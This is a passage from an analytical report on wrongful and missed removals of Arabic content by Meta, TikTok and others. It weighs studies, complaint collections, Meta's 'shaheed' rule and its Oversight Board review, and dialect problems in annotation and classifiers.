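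Annotators wanted to keep posts up in 71% of judgements when asked for their own opinion. They agreed with one another less when giving opinions (0.37) than when applying the rules (0.52), on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Even careful Arabic speakers with the rules in front of them disagreed fairly often, so some disagreement with Facebook would be normal.

Annotators generally agreed with Facebook about hate speech, including attacks on Jews, Indians and Arab atheists, but mostly disagreed with it about posts supporting Palestinians or Palestinian armed groups. For example, none of the ten annotators thought Facebook should remove a post asking God to have mercy on Sheikh Ahmed Yassin, the founder of Hamas. But Facebook banned praise for people involved in terrorism and listed Hamas as a dangerous organisation, so a reviewer could have removed the prayer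 while applying the rule as Facebook intended.

The annotators' guidelines included the ban on praising terrorists but did not name the groups it covered. When the annotators cleared a post about Hamas, they may have been disagreeing with Facebook's list or not applying it, rather than catching an error in enforcement. Many of the posts were about such groups, so this could affect a large part of the result. Other removals are harder to defend. One deleted post said that an ignorant Muslim woman means an ignorant nation and urged people to seek knowledge. Magdy and colleagues suggest that an algorithm may have mistaken support for women's education for hate speech against women. They published the posts and judgements, so another team could repeat the exercise with annotators who know which groups Meta has designated.

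The sample cannot give an error rate for Facebook's Arabic moderation. It came from one researcher's network, during a campaign to give Facebook's app one-star ratings, and 93% of participants described the company as highly biased. Only 4% of the responses came from Palestine, compared with 44% from Egypt, so the study is a poor test of BSR's concern about Palestinian Arabic. Two of the three authors say they sympathise with the Palestinians, and the third describes himself as neutral. Hiding the posts' origin from the annotators gave some protection against biased judgements, but could not correct for who chose to submit posts. The study had no Hebrew posts or non-Arab annotators for comparison.

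Facebook had temporarily stopped 55% of participants from posting or commenting, and had suspended the accounts of another 9%. Two-thirds of participants appealed, but only 16 had the restriction lifted. That is 3.6% of the whole sample and about 5% of those who appealed, far below the success rate of nearly half that the internal documents suggest. Recruitment may explain part of the gap, because participants needed a deleted post to submit, and people whose posts Facebook had already restored were less likely to have one. The two figures also cover different periods, and Magdy and colleagues collected theirs just after a crisis in which BSR found that Meta had too few reviewers.

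### Why complaints cannot give an error rate

Human Rights Watch collected a larger set of cases after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. It asked people of any viewpoint, in English, Arabic and Hebrew, to email evidence of online censorship concerning Israel and Palestine. By 28 November it had received 1,285 reports. Researchers examined screenshots and other evidence, and excluded cases that they could not substantiate, that were unrelated to the conflict, or that might involve incitement. Of the remaining 1,050 cases, 1,049 involved peaceful support for Palestine and one involved support for Israel.

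The cases came from more than 60 countries and included deleted posts, suspended accounts and restrictions lasting up to three months. More than 300 users provided evidence that they had been unable to appeal. But most of the content was in English, so the collection provides little evidence about how well Meta moderates Arabic. It better supports the view that people can lose harmless posts because of their subject, even in the language that platforms handle best.

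The ratio of 1,049 to one could arise without bias, even if Meta made mistakes at the same rate on both sides. Suppose users wrote fifty times as many pro-Palestinian posts as pro-Israeli ones, and people whose pro-Palestinian posts were removed were twenty times as likely to contact Human Rights Watch. Equal error rates would then produce about a thousand pro-Palestinian complaints for every pro-Israeli one. These numbers are hypothetical, and nobody outside Meta has the real ones.

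The Israeli newspaper Calcalist raised this objection in *Human Rights Watch report accusing Meta of censoring pro-Palestinian posts*, arguing that many Israelis distrust Human Rights Watch and would not send it complaints. It reported that the organisation had published its Hebrew appeal only on X, which few Israelis use, and added that people are unlikely to report a removal they think they deserved. Human Rights Watch wrote that its cases did not necessarily reflect the overall distribution of censorship, but still called the censorship "systemic and global". "Systemic" is defensible in that the same kinds of restriction each recurred more than a hundred times, but the cases cannot show how common such errors were among all moderation decisions.

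An error rate cannot be calculated from complaints alone, however many are collected. Complaints identify some of the wrongful removals, but the calculation also requires the total number of harmless posts or of removals. The collection in *The Platformicide of Palestine 2021–2025* (Cristiano, 2026) is more than three times as large but has the same limitation.

Fabio Cristiano, a researcher at Utrecht University, worked on a report with 7amleh, a Palestinian digital-rights organisation that lets users report moderation problems through an online form and takes up cases with Meta. The report covers 3,520 cases on Facebook and Instagram from January 2021 to December 2025. Meta reversed its decision in 926 of them, or 26%, after 7amleh raised the complaints. These reversals are useful evidence because Meta itself changed the outcome. They give a rough minimum for the number of decisions in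 the collection that Meta was unwilling to defend, since it never responded to 1,355 of 7amleh's 2,828 appeals. But the 26% covers only complaints in the collection, so it is weak evidence about other posts and accounts.

There were only 1,144 cases in which Cristiano could identify the rule that Meta had applied. The dangerous organisations policy accounted for 57% of these, including 128 of the 180 cases involving journalists. Meta reversed about 16% of the decisions made under that policy, a lower share than for the collection as a whole. This may be because more of those removals were correct under Meta's broad rule, or because Meta was more reluctant to reverse decisions involving terrorism, and the figures fit either explanation.

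Account suspensions made up 34% of all cases, and removals of individual posts 25%. For a journalist, losing an account is much worse than losing one post, so a count of deleted posts would miss much of the harm. But the higher share of suspensions doesn't mean that Meta generally suspends accounts more often than it deletes posts, because people who lose an account have more reason to ask 7amleh for help.

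The report also compares the periods before and after 7 October 2023. Meta acknowledged wrongly removing content in 14 of the earlier cases and 248 of the later ones, and Cristiano concludes that its moderation became less accurate. This is plausible because Meta lowered some of its thresholds after the attack. According to The Canary, a British news site, a BBC Arabic investigation also uncovered leaked documents showing that the company had made Instagram's algorithm "more aggressive" in moderating Palestinian users' comments that October. However, Meta may have become more willing to admit errors to 7amleh, which would raise the number of acknowledged mistakes even if accuracy had stayed the same.

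The evidence does not establish Cristiano's central claim that Meta's moderation amounts to an intentional erasure of Palestinians from its platforms. The researchers had a screenshot showing both the penalty and the content that led to it in only 620 cases, and Meta's motives would be hard to infer even from a complete record. Cristiano acknowledges that the data cannot show whether Meta is more likely to wrongly moderate Palestinian content than other content. The collection also covers content about Palestine in general, so it does not isolate Arabic.

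### Health advice and other platforms

The digital-rights organisation SMEX has documented mistakes that have little to do with war or terrorism. For *From Sharing to Silence* (2024), it surveyed fifteen organisations and individuals working on sexual and reproductive health in the Middle East and North Africa. Five said they had never faced a restriction on social media. SMEX then interviewed ten who had, and found examples on Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, X, YouTube and LinkedIn. Platforms had treated medical or educational material as sexual content, although every platform whose policies SMEX analysed allowed exceptions for such material.

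Half of the interviewees reported 15 to 20 restrictions on Facebook and Instagram in 2022, and four had lost access to an advertising account. Platforms usually approved their rejected advertisements after a review, which is good evidence that the first decisions were often wrong in this small group. But SMEX chose the interviewees because they had experienced restrictions, so their experiences cannot show how often platforms remove health posts in Arabic.

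According to SMEX's *The New Rules of the Game*, the problem continued in early 2025, when Instagram and TikTok flagged several Arabic posts that used accurate terms such as "contraception" and "menopause". The platforms removed many of these posts or shadow-banned them, which means reducing their visibility without telling the user. YouTube often stopped videos on reproductive health from earning advertising money, and X often labelled Arabic posts on it as sensitive. Educators responded by replacing the word for menstruation with a moon emoji or moving their work to private messaging groups, where fewer people would see it.

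SMEX says that platforms treat this material more harshly in Arabic than in English. Mariam Jabali, who founded a health education initiative, told SMEX that the same post might pass in English but be flagged in Arabic. Comparing the same post in both languages is more useful than counting removals, because it holds the content constant. But SMEX did not publish a set of matched posts or say how often the outcomes differed.

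Two of its examples suggest that poor language coverage can sometimes protect a post. Ghewa Nasr, who works in Arabic-language health media, said that Instagram stories linking to a video about sexual pleasure lost views after her team added English subtitles. A sexual health centre in Lebanon writes in Lebanese dialect instead of formal Arabic to reduce the chance of being flagged. If a filter recognises sexual vocabulary better in English and formal Arabic than in Lebanese dialect, some harmless posts in the dialect will escape it. These are anecdotes, and ordinary changes in an audience could explain the lost views, but they are a reason to doubt that weaker technology always leads to more wrongful removals.

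SMEX later wrote that its own 2025 analysis had found platforms "systematically" removing accurate Arabic health content. If that analysis is *The New Rules of the Game*, "systematically" is too strong, because the article is based on examples and interviews and gives no removal rate. The examples do show that platforms also wrongly restrict Arabic content unrelated to the conflict in Israel and Palestine.

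Evidence about political speech on other platforms is thinner. Aspen and Singh, writing for the Middle East Institute, reported that TikTok deleted the account of QNN, a Palestinian news network, in 2021. QNN's editor said that he regained access only after issuing a press release, and that TikTok never explained the deletion. The reinstatement suggests the deletion was a mistake, but one case cannot show whether TikTok makes such mistakes more often in Arabic. 7amleh's records from the year after October 2023 point to a wider problem. According to The Canary's summary, they include 1,551 reported violations, 69% on Meta's platforms and 31% elsewhere. People may be more aware that they can report Meta's decisions than those of other companies, so these shares are a poor guide to which platform makes more mistakes.

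TikTok publishes much larger numbers, but they are counts of removals. TechPlugged's *TikTok Removed 11.7 Million Videos Across the Middle East in Q4 2025* gives the total for Egypt, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Iraq and Lebanon, including 4.7 million in Iraq. TikTok found 99.9% of these videos before any user reported them. That percentage measures how early TikTok detected the videos, so a system that removed harmless videos by mistake could also score 99.9%. If TikTok later reinstated the same share in these countries as it did worldwide in the previous quarter, about 4%, it would have restored roughly half a million videos. The actual number could be far higher or lower, since TechPlugged's regional figures do not include reinstatements. They are also divided by country, not by language.

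| Source | Sample | Main result | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook Papers, as reported in Dawn | Internal documents from late 2020; number of posts checked unknown | A 77% error figure of unclear meaning; errors in nearly half of appealed Arabic removals | Employees knew of serious errors in Arabic moderation | The error rate for all Arabic posts |
| Magdy and colleagues | 448 deleted Arabic posts, each judged by ten annotators | At least seven annotators found no violation in 53% of posts | Many removals looked wrong to Arab readers applying a version of the rules | The share of all Arabic removals that were wrong, or a comparison with Hebrew |
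| Human Rights Watch | 1,050 reported cases, mostly in English | 1,049 involved support for Palestine | Meta restricted peaceful posts in many countries | Whether errors were more common for one side or language |
| Cristiano | 3,520 cases reported to 7amleh | Meta reversed 926 decisions | Meta changed many decisions when 7amleh challenged them | The overall error rate, or Meta's intent |
| SMEX | Fifteen survey responses and ten interviews, with later examples | Platforms restricted Arabic health information as sexual content | The problem extends beyond war and beyond Meta | How often it happens, or how much more often than in English |
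| TikTok's figures, as reported by TechPlugged | 11.8 million removals in five countries | TikTok found 99.9% before a user report | The scale of moderation in the region | How many removals were mistakes |

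## How did the rule on one word, "shaheed", cause so many removals?

Moderators can apply Meta's rules correctly and still delete posts that Arab readers consider harmless, as may have happened with the prayer for the founder of Hamas. A classifier that applied the same rules more accurately would delete such posts more reliably.

The best-documented example of a rule that produced errors like this is Meta's rule on the Arabic word *shaheed*. Until late 2024, it required the removal of any post in which a user called a designated person a shaheed in their own words, whatever else the post contained.

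### From "shaheed" to "martyr" to praise

The usual English translation of "shaheed" is "martyr", but the Arabic word covers much more. According to the Oversight Board's *Referring to Designated Dangerous Individuals as “Shaheed”* (2024), people use it for those who die in war, in a natural disaster or while performing a religious duty. It is also a first name and, in some places, a surname. New Zealand's government used the plural, *shuhada*, for the victims of the Christchurch mosque shootings. Many other languages have borrowed the word, and reporters in Pakistan apply it to people designated as dangerous whose violent ideology they do not share.

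When Meta asked the Board for advice, it explained that it had presumed "shaheed" meant "martyr" (Meta, 2023). English speakers who call someone a martyr usually approve of the person's cause, so Meta treated "shaheed" as praise, which its dangerous organisations policy prohibited. The public rules gave the example "Timothy McVeigh is a martyr", referring to the man who bombed a federal building in Oklahoma City in 1995. Meta translated "martyr" as "shaheed" in the Arabic version.

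*A step in the right direction*, a statement from the digital-rights organisation Access Now, quotes a staff member calling the rule "the wholesale ban of a word". That slightly overstates the rule, since Meta let users apply the word to anyone it had not designated. But Meta keeps its list of designated people secret, so users could not always know whether the rule applied to the person they were writing about.

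The policy's usual exceptions for news reporting, neutral discussion and condemnation did not apply to "shaheed". A newspaper could quote a mourner who called a dead commander a shaheed, but Meta would remove the post if the newspaper itself used the word.

The user also received a severe strike, which leads to suspension faster than an ordinary one. Facebook pages reach their penalty limits sooner than personal accounts, so Meta expected the rule to affect news outlets and other widely followed pages more often than ordinary users. Users can now avoid a first strike by taking a course, but this would be little help with a penalty like this because the option excludes the glorification of dangerous organisations, according to the Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report* (2025).

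### How many removals?

Meta estimated that "shaheed" accounted for more removals than any other word or phrase on its platforms. It added in a footnote that it had not run a statistical analysis and was relying on feedback from its policy experts and reviewers. The Board repeats the claim as fact in its annual report, without this caveat.

Meta analysed content reviewed between 18 November 2021 and 18 January 2022, and found that removals for the word "shaheed" were the largest single category under its dangerous organisations policy. It published no count or percentage. The Oversight Board later wrote that millions of users had unfairly lost posts, but gave no source for the number.

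Meta conceded that it might be removing significant amounts of speech that was not meant as praise, particularly by Arabic speakers. This is good evidence that the problem was real, because Meta had little reason to exaggerate the effects of its own rule.

### Errors of rule and errors of detection

An error of detection occurs when a person or machine misapplies a rule and removes a post that the rule allows. An error of rule occurs when they apply the rule correctly but remove a post that doesn't contribute to the harm the rule was meant to prevent. Meta wanted to reduce the risk of offline violence, and it accepted that it was removing posts that did not contribute to that risk.

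Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 posts call designated people shaheed, and 300 of them praise those people. Under the old rule, a flawless classifier would delete all 1,000. Auditors who checked the removals against the rule would find no mistakes, but 700 of the deleted posts would be harmless, so the false discovery rate measured against the rule's purpose would be 70%. A worse classifier that missed half of the posts at random would delete only about 350 harmless ones.

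Appeals cannot correct errors of rule, because the second reviewer applies the same rule as the first.

The Board argued that the ban also caused detection errors because it discouraged reviewers from considering a post's context. For example, someone might call a relative killed in a terrorist attack a shaheed and condemn the attackers by name. The old rule allowed this because the relative was not a designated person. But the post would contain both the word and the names of designated people, so a hurried reviewer or a crude classifier could easily remove it.

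In the case about reclaimed Arabic insults that the Board decided in 2022, Meta's only errors were in detection, because the written rule already had an exception that covered the post. Meta has since let users explain the context when they appeal a hate speech removal, and has audited its slur lists for 22 countries that held elections in 2024. Letting users explain the context would help more in a case like this, where the user's purpose decided whether the post broke the rule.

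Meta's ban on sharing a designated group's official statements can also cause wrongful removals, even when moderators understand the post and apply the rule correctly. In an October 2025 decision on posts from Syria, the Oversight Board noted that civilians in fast-moving conflicts share information to keep one another safe. If Meta has designated only one side, residents might be able to share the government's announcements but not a warning from the armed group approaching their town.

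### The options Meta put to the Board

Meta had begun reconsidering its approach to "shaheed" in 2020. It consulted 44 people and organisations, who did not agree on an alternative, and it left the rule unchanged. In 2023 it offered the Board three options:

- Keep removing every post that calls a designated person a shaheed. This was the easiest policy to enforce, but it would remove the most content.
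- Allow the word only in permitted contexts, such as news reporting, academic debate or condemnation, and only if the post contained no other praise and no "signal of violence". Reviewers would first have to establish the context, which Meta expected to raise costs and could lead to more mistakes.
- Allow the word unless the post also contained other praise or support, or a signal of violence. Meta thought this would be easier to enforce than judging the context, because reviewers and classifiers could ignore the word itself.

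The Board had nearly finished its opinion when Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023. It delayed publication until March 2024 to study how people were using the word during the war. The majority recommended a version of the most permissive option.

Meta had proposed six signals of violence, and the Board reduced them to three: an image of a weapon, a statement of intent to use or carry a weapon (or encouragement to do so), and a reference to an event that Meta had designated, such as a terrorist attack. The Board rejected "military language" and references to arson or looting as too broad. It also considered a separate signal for calls to violence unnecessary because another Meta policy already prohibited them.

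The Board wanted the exceptions for reporting, neutral discussion and condemnation to apply even when a signal was present. News reports of a militant's death often show him holding a weapon, so without those exceptions the new rule would still have removed ordinary journalism.

### A complaint about a road

One of the Board's examples is a resident who complains on Facebook about the state of a local road. The road is named after a dead man whom Meta has designated, and its name includes "Shaheed".

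Under the old rule, moderators removed any post that called a designated person a "shaheed", and the user received a severe strike. This applied even if the user was complaining about a road named after that person. Meta acknowledged that it removed similar references to places and institutions.

Under the Board's version, the moderator looks for praise of the man's violence, another violation or one of the three signals. The complaint contains none of these, so it stays up. Small changes to the post can alter the result:

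| Change to the post | Old rule | Board's version |
|---|---|---|
| No change | Remove | Keep |
| The user adds a photo of the road that includes a mural of the man with a rifle | Remove | Keep if the moderator recognises neutral discussion; otherwise remove because of the weapon |
| The user adds that the man's attacks were justified | Remove | Remove as glorification |
| The user posts only the man's portrait and the word "shaheed" | Remove | Probably remove, because the user's intent is unclear |
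| The road is named after someone Meta has not designated | Keep | Keep |

Condolences are harder to classify. Meta's policy still allows it to remove "positive references" to the most dangerous groups and people, even if they do not glorify violence. If someone writes "Shaheed" before a designated man's name and asks God to have mercy on him, the Board's version of the rule prevents Meta from treating the word alone as a violation. A moderator could still remove the post as a positive reference because of the prayer.

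### The case for keeping the ban

People do use "shaheed" to celebrate killers. *Shaheed* (2024), by CyberWell, a group that monitors antisemitism online, includes a post praising Saleh al-Arouri, a founding commander of Hamas's military wing. Another post celebrates a man who attacked Israeli civilians with a knife that March and killed one.

CyberWell had earlier examined 300 Facebook posts containing "shaheed" and concluded that praise for dangerous people was easy to find. But it chose posts already flagged as highly likely to be antisemitic, so they cannot show how often people use the word for such praise.

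The Board's researchers reviewed more than 12,000 public posts after October 2023 and found only two that supported Hamas. Nearly all the others described Palestinian casualties in Gaza. This sample may understate support for Hamas, because the researchers could see only posts that Meta had left up while the ban was in force, and posts praising Hamas fighters were among those it was most likely to have removed.

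The Board was relying on Meta's other rules to catch glorification, but CyberWell found posts that broke those rules and were still online. This is CyberWell's best argument, and a good reason to doubt that the other rules would be enough. But Meta had also failed to remove those posts under the ban, which suggests that the ban offered less protection than its supporters hoped.

Meta told the Board that even if people could review every use of "shaheed", they often couldn't tell what the user meant. A blanket ban mostly avoids the need to judge intent and should produce more consistent decisions. A rule that depends on context reduces errors caused by the rule itself but leaves more room for errors in applying it, especially if the reviewer doesn't understand the user's dialect.

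Meta had no concrete data connecting this kind of speech with violence offline. It cited three court cases. In two, men convicted of terrorism offences had written in private messages that they wanted to die as a shaheed. In the third, an Israeli court convicted the poet Dareen Tatour of incitement over a poem that urged people to "follow the caravan of martyrs". The messages are evidence that the word can matter to people drawn to violence, but the men were writing about their own deaths, so a ban on calling designated people shaheed would probably not have covered what they wrote.

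A minority of the Board disagreed with the recommendation. Some thought that terrorist groups' use of the word to glorify attackers was dangerous enough to justify the ban. Others preferred caution because nobody had adequate data on the harm or the wrongful removals, and some favoured allowing the word only in certain contexts. The majority had the stronger case, since the ban's benefit was speculative and Meta had admitted that the ban was suppressing harmless speech. But better data could have changed that judgement.

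### What changed after Meta accepted

Before accepting the three signals, Meta's staff tested them on a sample of real posts from countries where the word was common. According to Meta's *PAO on the treatment of the term “shaheed”* (2024), the initial results indicated that the signals, together with Meta's other rules, would catch the most potentially harmful content without restricting speech disproportionately. Meta did not publish the sample size or the number of errors. It accepted the change on 2 July 2024. The Jerusalem Post reported that the Combat Antisemitism Movement accused Meta of double standards towards Jews.

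Meta agreed to implement five of the Board's seven recommendations in full and two in part, but declined to publish accuracy results by language. In October 2024 it told the Board that it had changed its internal guidance to allow people to call dead designated individuals shaheed in social and political discourse, including news reporting, neutral discussion and condemnation. Meta removes posts that fall outside those contexts and contain one of the three signals.

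Meta planned to update its public rules in 2025, but in its report on the second half of that year it wrote that it was still finalising the wording. In late November 2026, the public version of the policy, *Dangerous organisations and individuals*, still mentioned neither "shaheed" nor the three signals. Meta did describe the change in a short web page, *Expanding Free Expression Across Cultural and Civic Discourse* (2025), but users who had stopped writing the word after a severe strike could not learn from the policy that Meta had relaxed the rule.

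The only published measure of the effect comes from the Board, which used a Meta database to count public Facebook and Instagram posts that contained "shaheed" and had more than 50,000 views. The daily number was 19.5% higher from October 2024 to April 2025 than from March to August 2024. If the Board's total of 31,498 posts covers both periods in full, the average rose from about 72 posts a day to about 86.

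This is weak evidence that the new rule caused the increase. Israel killed Hassan Nasrallah, the leader of Hezbollah, in late September 2024 and Yahya Sinwar, the leader of Hamas, in mid-October. Those deaths would probably have increased the number of widely viewed posts containing the word under either rule. The Board had no comparison group, such as a similar word whose rule had not changed. It also counted every use of "shaheed", including the many that Meta had always allowed, and did not report how many of the additional posts glorified violence. Posts with over 50,000 views are also a poor guide to what happened to ordinary users.

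A more convincing test would apply the old and new rules to the same random sample of posts containing the word, including posts that Meta had removed. Reviewers could then count the harmless posts that only the new rule would keep up and the harmful ones that it would let through. The test Meta ran before accepting the change may have been similar, but outsiders cannot tell without the figures.

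### Automation after January 2025

In January 2025, Meta announced that it would cut back its automated enforcement to make fewer mistakes. For less serious violations, it would generally wait for a user to report a post before acting. It kept automated detection for the most serious violations, including terrorism, so the change did little to prevent wrongful removals under the dangerous organisations policy. Meta had told the Board that a classifier for "General Language – Arabic" carried out an initial review under that policy.

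For years, reviewers following the old rule would have labelled harmless uses of "shaheed" as violations. A classifier trained on those labels could keep flagging road names and news reports after the rule had changed, so an error in the rule would become an error in detection. Meta told the Board in 2023 that the most permissive option would require adjusting its classifier but not significantly retraining it. In its later updates on the recommendation, Meta described new guidance for reviewers but did not mention whether it had adjusted the classifier.

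## Why do these errors fall on Arabic?

Meta's old rule on "shaheed" explains many removals, but not why Instagram flagged Arabic posts about menopause or why Facebook missed hate speech in Iraqi dialect. A platform that removes too many harmless Arabic posts may be acting on weak suspicion, or it may be bad at telling harmless Arabic from harmful Arabic. The first fault leaves fewer harmful posts up and the second leaves more, so evidence about missed posts helps to tell them apart.

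### A strict threshold or a poor classifier

A moderation classifier gives most harmless posts low scores and most harmful posts high ones, but the scores overlap because some harmless posts look like threats and some threats look like jokes. Lowering the threshold for removal means fewer missed violations but more wrongful removals. If the classifier separates the two groups poorly, both kinds of error become more common, and moving the threshold cannot reduce both.

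In the three imaginary systems below, the two groups' scores follow bell curves of the same width. The curves' centres are three standard deviations apart in the first two rows and two apart in the third. The lower threshold is half a standard deviation below the midpoint between the centres.

| Classifier | Threshold | Harmless posts removed | Harmful posts missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separates well | Midway between the groups | 7% | 7% |
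| Separates well | Lower | 16% | 2% |
| Separates poorly | Midway between the groups | 16% | 16% |

The second and third systems remove harmless posts equally often, but the third misses about seven times as many harmful posts. A count of wrongful removals would not show this difference.

Platforms also miss harmful Arabic posts. ISD and BSR both found that Meta had left up hate speech, incitement or support for terrorism. CADE's *Arabic-speaking women face growing online harms as platform moderation gaps persist* summarises an analysis of abuse on several platforms. During Iraq's 2025 election campaign, a fabricated sexual video of the politician Aliya Nasif stayed online despite public denials and fact-checks. In Yemen, women facing blackmail struggled to report it to Facebook until local organisations intervened. These two cases are weak evidence about text classifiers, since one involved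 a faked video and the other a reporting system that victims struggled to use.

Errors in both directions suggest that a system separates harmful from acceptable speech poorly, but they could also come from different systems. A platform might have an overly strict terrorism classifier and a harassment classifier that misses most abuse. Testing models on the same set of comments is therefore more informative. *What Majority Labels Hide* (Bazaid and Zubiaga, 2026) does this with 6,731 YouTube comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic. Three native speakers of each dialect judged whether the comments were sexist. The study then tested two small Arabic models trained on these judgements and several large language models.

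The trained models flagged 12–14% of the comments that no annotator considered sexist, and missed 20–22% of those that all three considered sexist. GPT-5.6 Terra, a general-purpose model, was stricter. It flagged 18–23% of the first group, including religious advice about modest dress, and missed only 7% of the second. Its overall score was still close to that of the better of the trained models, at 0.80 against 0.77 out of 1. Four language models built for Arabic flagged 27–52% of the comments that nobody considered sexist and had lower overall scores, which suggests that they were poor at telling sexist comments from others.

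These rates would probably be lower for everyday comments, because Bazaid and Zubiaga chose videos on contentious subjects and deliberately included more comments that looked sexist. They also had no English comments for comparison.

### Labels from people who do not know the dialect

BSR suspected that Meta's classifiers had learned reviewers' misunderstandings of Palestinian Arabic. *Towards Responsible Natural Language Annotation for the Varieties of Arabic* (Bergman and Diab, 2022), by two Meta researchers, had already reported a related test. The researchers sampled about 3,000 Facebook posts from each of ten Arab countries. Annotators living in Morocco had labelled these posts for hate speech, and experts from each country then decided whether Facebook should delete or ignore them.

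Judged against the experts' labels, the annotators in Morocco were most accurate on Moroccan posts, at 87%. They were also significantly more lenient towards Moroccan posts than towards posts from any other country except Saudi Arabia, where the usable sample was much smaller. Bergman and Diab suggest that the annotators may have understood Moroccan jokes and idioms better, or given fellow Moroccans the benefit of the doubt. In either case, a classifier trained on their labels would delete more harmless posts from other countries.

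The Moroccan posts may have been easier to judge, which would weaken the accuracy result. Moroccan experts agreed with one another 92% of the time, compared with 64% for Egyptian experts. Easier posts are less likely to explain the difference in leniency, because the researchers' method estimated strictness separately from the ability to tell hateful posts from harmless ones.

Some words and phrases change meaning between dialects, so a reviewer who doesn't know the dialect of a post can wrongly remove it or miss abuse. One common phrase means "may you have good health" in Levantine Arabic, which includes Palestinian and Lebanese, but "go to hell" in Moroccan Arabic. A Moroccan reviewer could therefore mistake a Lebanese blessing for abuse. The word *zamel* is a slur in Morocco and a type of singing in Yemen, so a Yemeni reviewer might leave a Moroccan insult online.

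There is some reason to expect automated moderation to remove harmless Arabic posts more often than it misses harmful ones. In *Estimating the Level of Dialectness Predicts Interannotator Agreement in Multi-dialect Arabic Datasets*, Keleg, Magdy and Goldwater (2024) found that annotators usually agreed less as text diverged further from Standard Arabic. This pattern was most consistent for text that most annotators considered inoffensive. They tentatively suggest that a reader can recognise an insult from one familiar word, but has to understand the whole sentence to be sure it is harmless.

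The evidence that knowing a dialect helps annotators is weaker for sarcasm. *The Effect of Arabic Dialect Familiarity on Data Annotation* (Abu Farha and Magdy, 2022) used sentences whose writers had said whether they were being sarcastic, so the correct answers did not depend on other readers. Annotators generally did best on Egyptian, which most of them knew, or on their own dialect. But there were only 22 annotators, including one Gulf speaker, and some did better on dialects they said they did not know.

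The problem extends beyond Meta. According to the review *Toxic language detection* (2023), many creators of Arabic datasets describe their annotators as native Arabic speakers without naming their dialects.

### How companies assign moderators in the Maghreb

The Center for Democracy and Technology, an American organisation that campaigns for civil liberties online, studied moderation in Morocco, Algeria and Tunisia. Its report, *Moderating Maghrebi Arabic Content on Social Media* (Elswah, 2024), draws on interviews with six current or former moderators, six people who had worked at Meta, Twitter, YouTube or TikTok, and two digital-rights advocates. Elswah also held five focus groups with more than 25 internet users, surveyed 111 users and organised a discussion with language-technology researchers.

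Moderators for Meta and TikTok told Elswah that they received posts from any Arab country, regardless of their own dialect. They worked for outside contractors, which required moderate English and tested new staff on Arabic dialects after training that could last about a month. One moderator blamed most mistakes on not understanding the language. A TikTok moderator had to judge about 170 videos a day, spending 20 seconds to a minute on each, which left little time to look up an unfamiliar phrase.

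TikTok divided the region into three parts, each with its own list of slurs and cultural rules. For example, it allowed videos of women in short sleeves in Egypt and Morocco but not in the Gulf. Such rules can prevent some cultural mistakes, but moderators found them confusing, and experienced staff wrote their own guide for new colleagues. TikTok later merged two of the regions, which put Palestine and Syria in the same group as Sudan and the Gulf.

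About 41% of the survey participants said a platform had removed or restricted their content, and most of those people suspected a political motive. The survey cannot show whether they were right, or how often platforms make mistakes in the Maghreb. The moderators' accounts are better evidence because the moderators knew first-hand what work they received, but six people cannot represent a whole industry. Elswah interviewed them between March and May 2024, before Meta began routing posts by dialect.

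Content creators also told Elswah that Instagram instantly hid comments containing "Allahu akbar" ("God is the greatest"), which people use in prayer and to express joy. A language-technology researcher at a social media company suggested that nobody on the team training the model had known enough to prevent this. That is a guess about one phrase, but it is plausible because former employees of several companies said these teams did not require members to know the languages or cultures concerned.

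### How much thin data explains

A model trained on little Moroccan Arabic may give a Moroccan word the meaning it has in another dialect. The same researcher told Elswah that models trained on Moroccan or Algerian Arabic often did worse than those trained on Standard Arabic because they had too little data. Training sets also contained too few examples of Arabizi and of sentences that mix Arabic with another language, such as French.

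*ArabicDialectSafety* (Zaghouani, Biswas and colleagues, 2026) only partly supports this explanation. Native speakers wrote its 24,051 harmful and harmless prompts in Standard Arabic and five dialects. The best classifier scored 0.85 out of 1 on Moroccan and between 0.95 and 0.97 on the other varieties. The researchers suggest this is because Moroccan differs more from the other varieties and had less training data. But Algerian had less than half as many prompts as Moroccan, and the classifier still scored 0.95 on it.

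Scores may also differ between dialects because the prompts covered different subjects. All the harmless Algerian and Palestinian prompts were in the adult-content category, which had no harmful prompts in those dialects. A classifier could therefore do well in those dialects by recognising the subject. The harmless Moroccan prompts were about self-harm, violence and harassment, as were many of the harmful ones, so they were harder to tell apart. Because a classifier could sort the Palestinian prompts by subject, the high score of 0.97 for that dialect is little reason to dismiss BSR's concern about it.

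In Bazaid and Zubiaga's test, GPT-5.6 Terra did best on Moroccan comments and worst on Egyptian ones, although Egyptian Arabic usually has more data. Scarce data is still a likely cause of errors, but the amount of text available in a dialect does not reliably predict how many errors a particular model will make.

### What changes in a crisis

The clearest case of a stricter threshold comes from October 2023. Ynetnews' *Meta struggles to police rules amid Israel-Gaza war* reports that Instagram comments in Israel, Lebanon and the Palestinian territories rose to between five and ten times their previous level. Meta normally required 80% certainty before its systems removed an inflammatory comment. The Middle East Institute reports that Meta lowered this to 40% in Israel, Lebanon, Syria, Egypt and the Palestinian territories, then to 25% in the Palestinian territories alone.

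If the scores were accurate probabilities of breaking the rules, three in four comments scoring 25% would be harmless, compared with one in five at the normal threshold of 80%. At the 25% threshold, a Palestinian could lose a comment that would have stayed up if someone in Egypt had written it. This is strong evidence of unequal treatment by location, although English comments from Gaza would be affected too if the lower threshold covered every language.

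Meta's reason, according to a Meta manager in *Inside Meta, Debate Over What's Fair in Suppressing Comments* (2023), a Wall Street Journal story, was that hateful comments kept appearing after the first change, especially from the Palestinian territories. Employees objected on an internal forum for Muslim staff.

A company can also make its rules stricter during a crisis. In May 2021, Meta declared Israel, the West Bank and Gaza a "temporary high-risk location", according to a footnote by BSR. This restricted calls to bring weapons there and led Meta to enforce its rule against veiled threats more rigorously. Judging a veiled threat requires understanding its context well, and Meta was already short of Arabic- and Hebrew-speaking reviewers. The stricter rules covered both languages, so they can explain a general rise in mistakes but not, by themselves, a difference between Arabic and Hebrew.

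### Which posts receive scrutiny

A system that is equally accurate in every language will still make more mistakes in a language where it checks more posts. One reason Meta checks more Arabic posts is its list of dangerous organisations and people. The Intercept's *Revealed* published a leaked copy in 2021, with more than 4,000 entries. Terrorism accounted for 70% of the strictest tier, and most of the groups and people in the terrorism category were from the Middle East or South Asia. Only a few dozen of the more than a thousand terrorist groups listed were based in North America or Western Europe.

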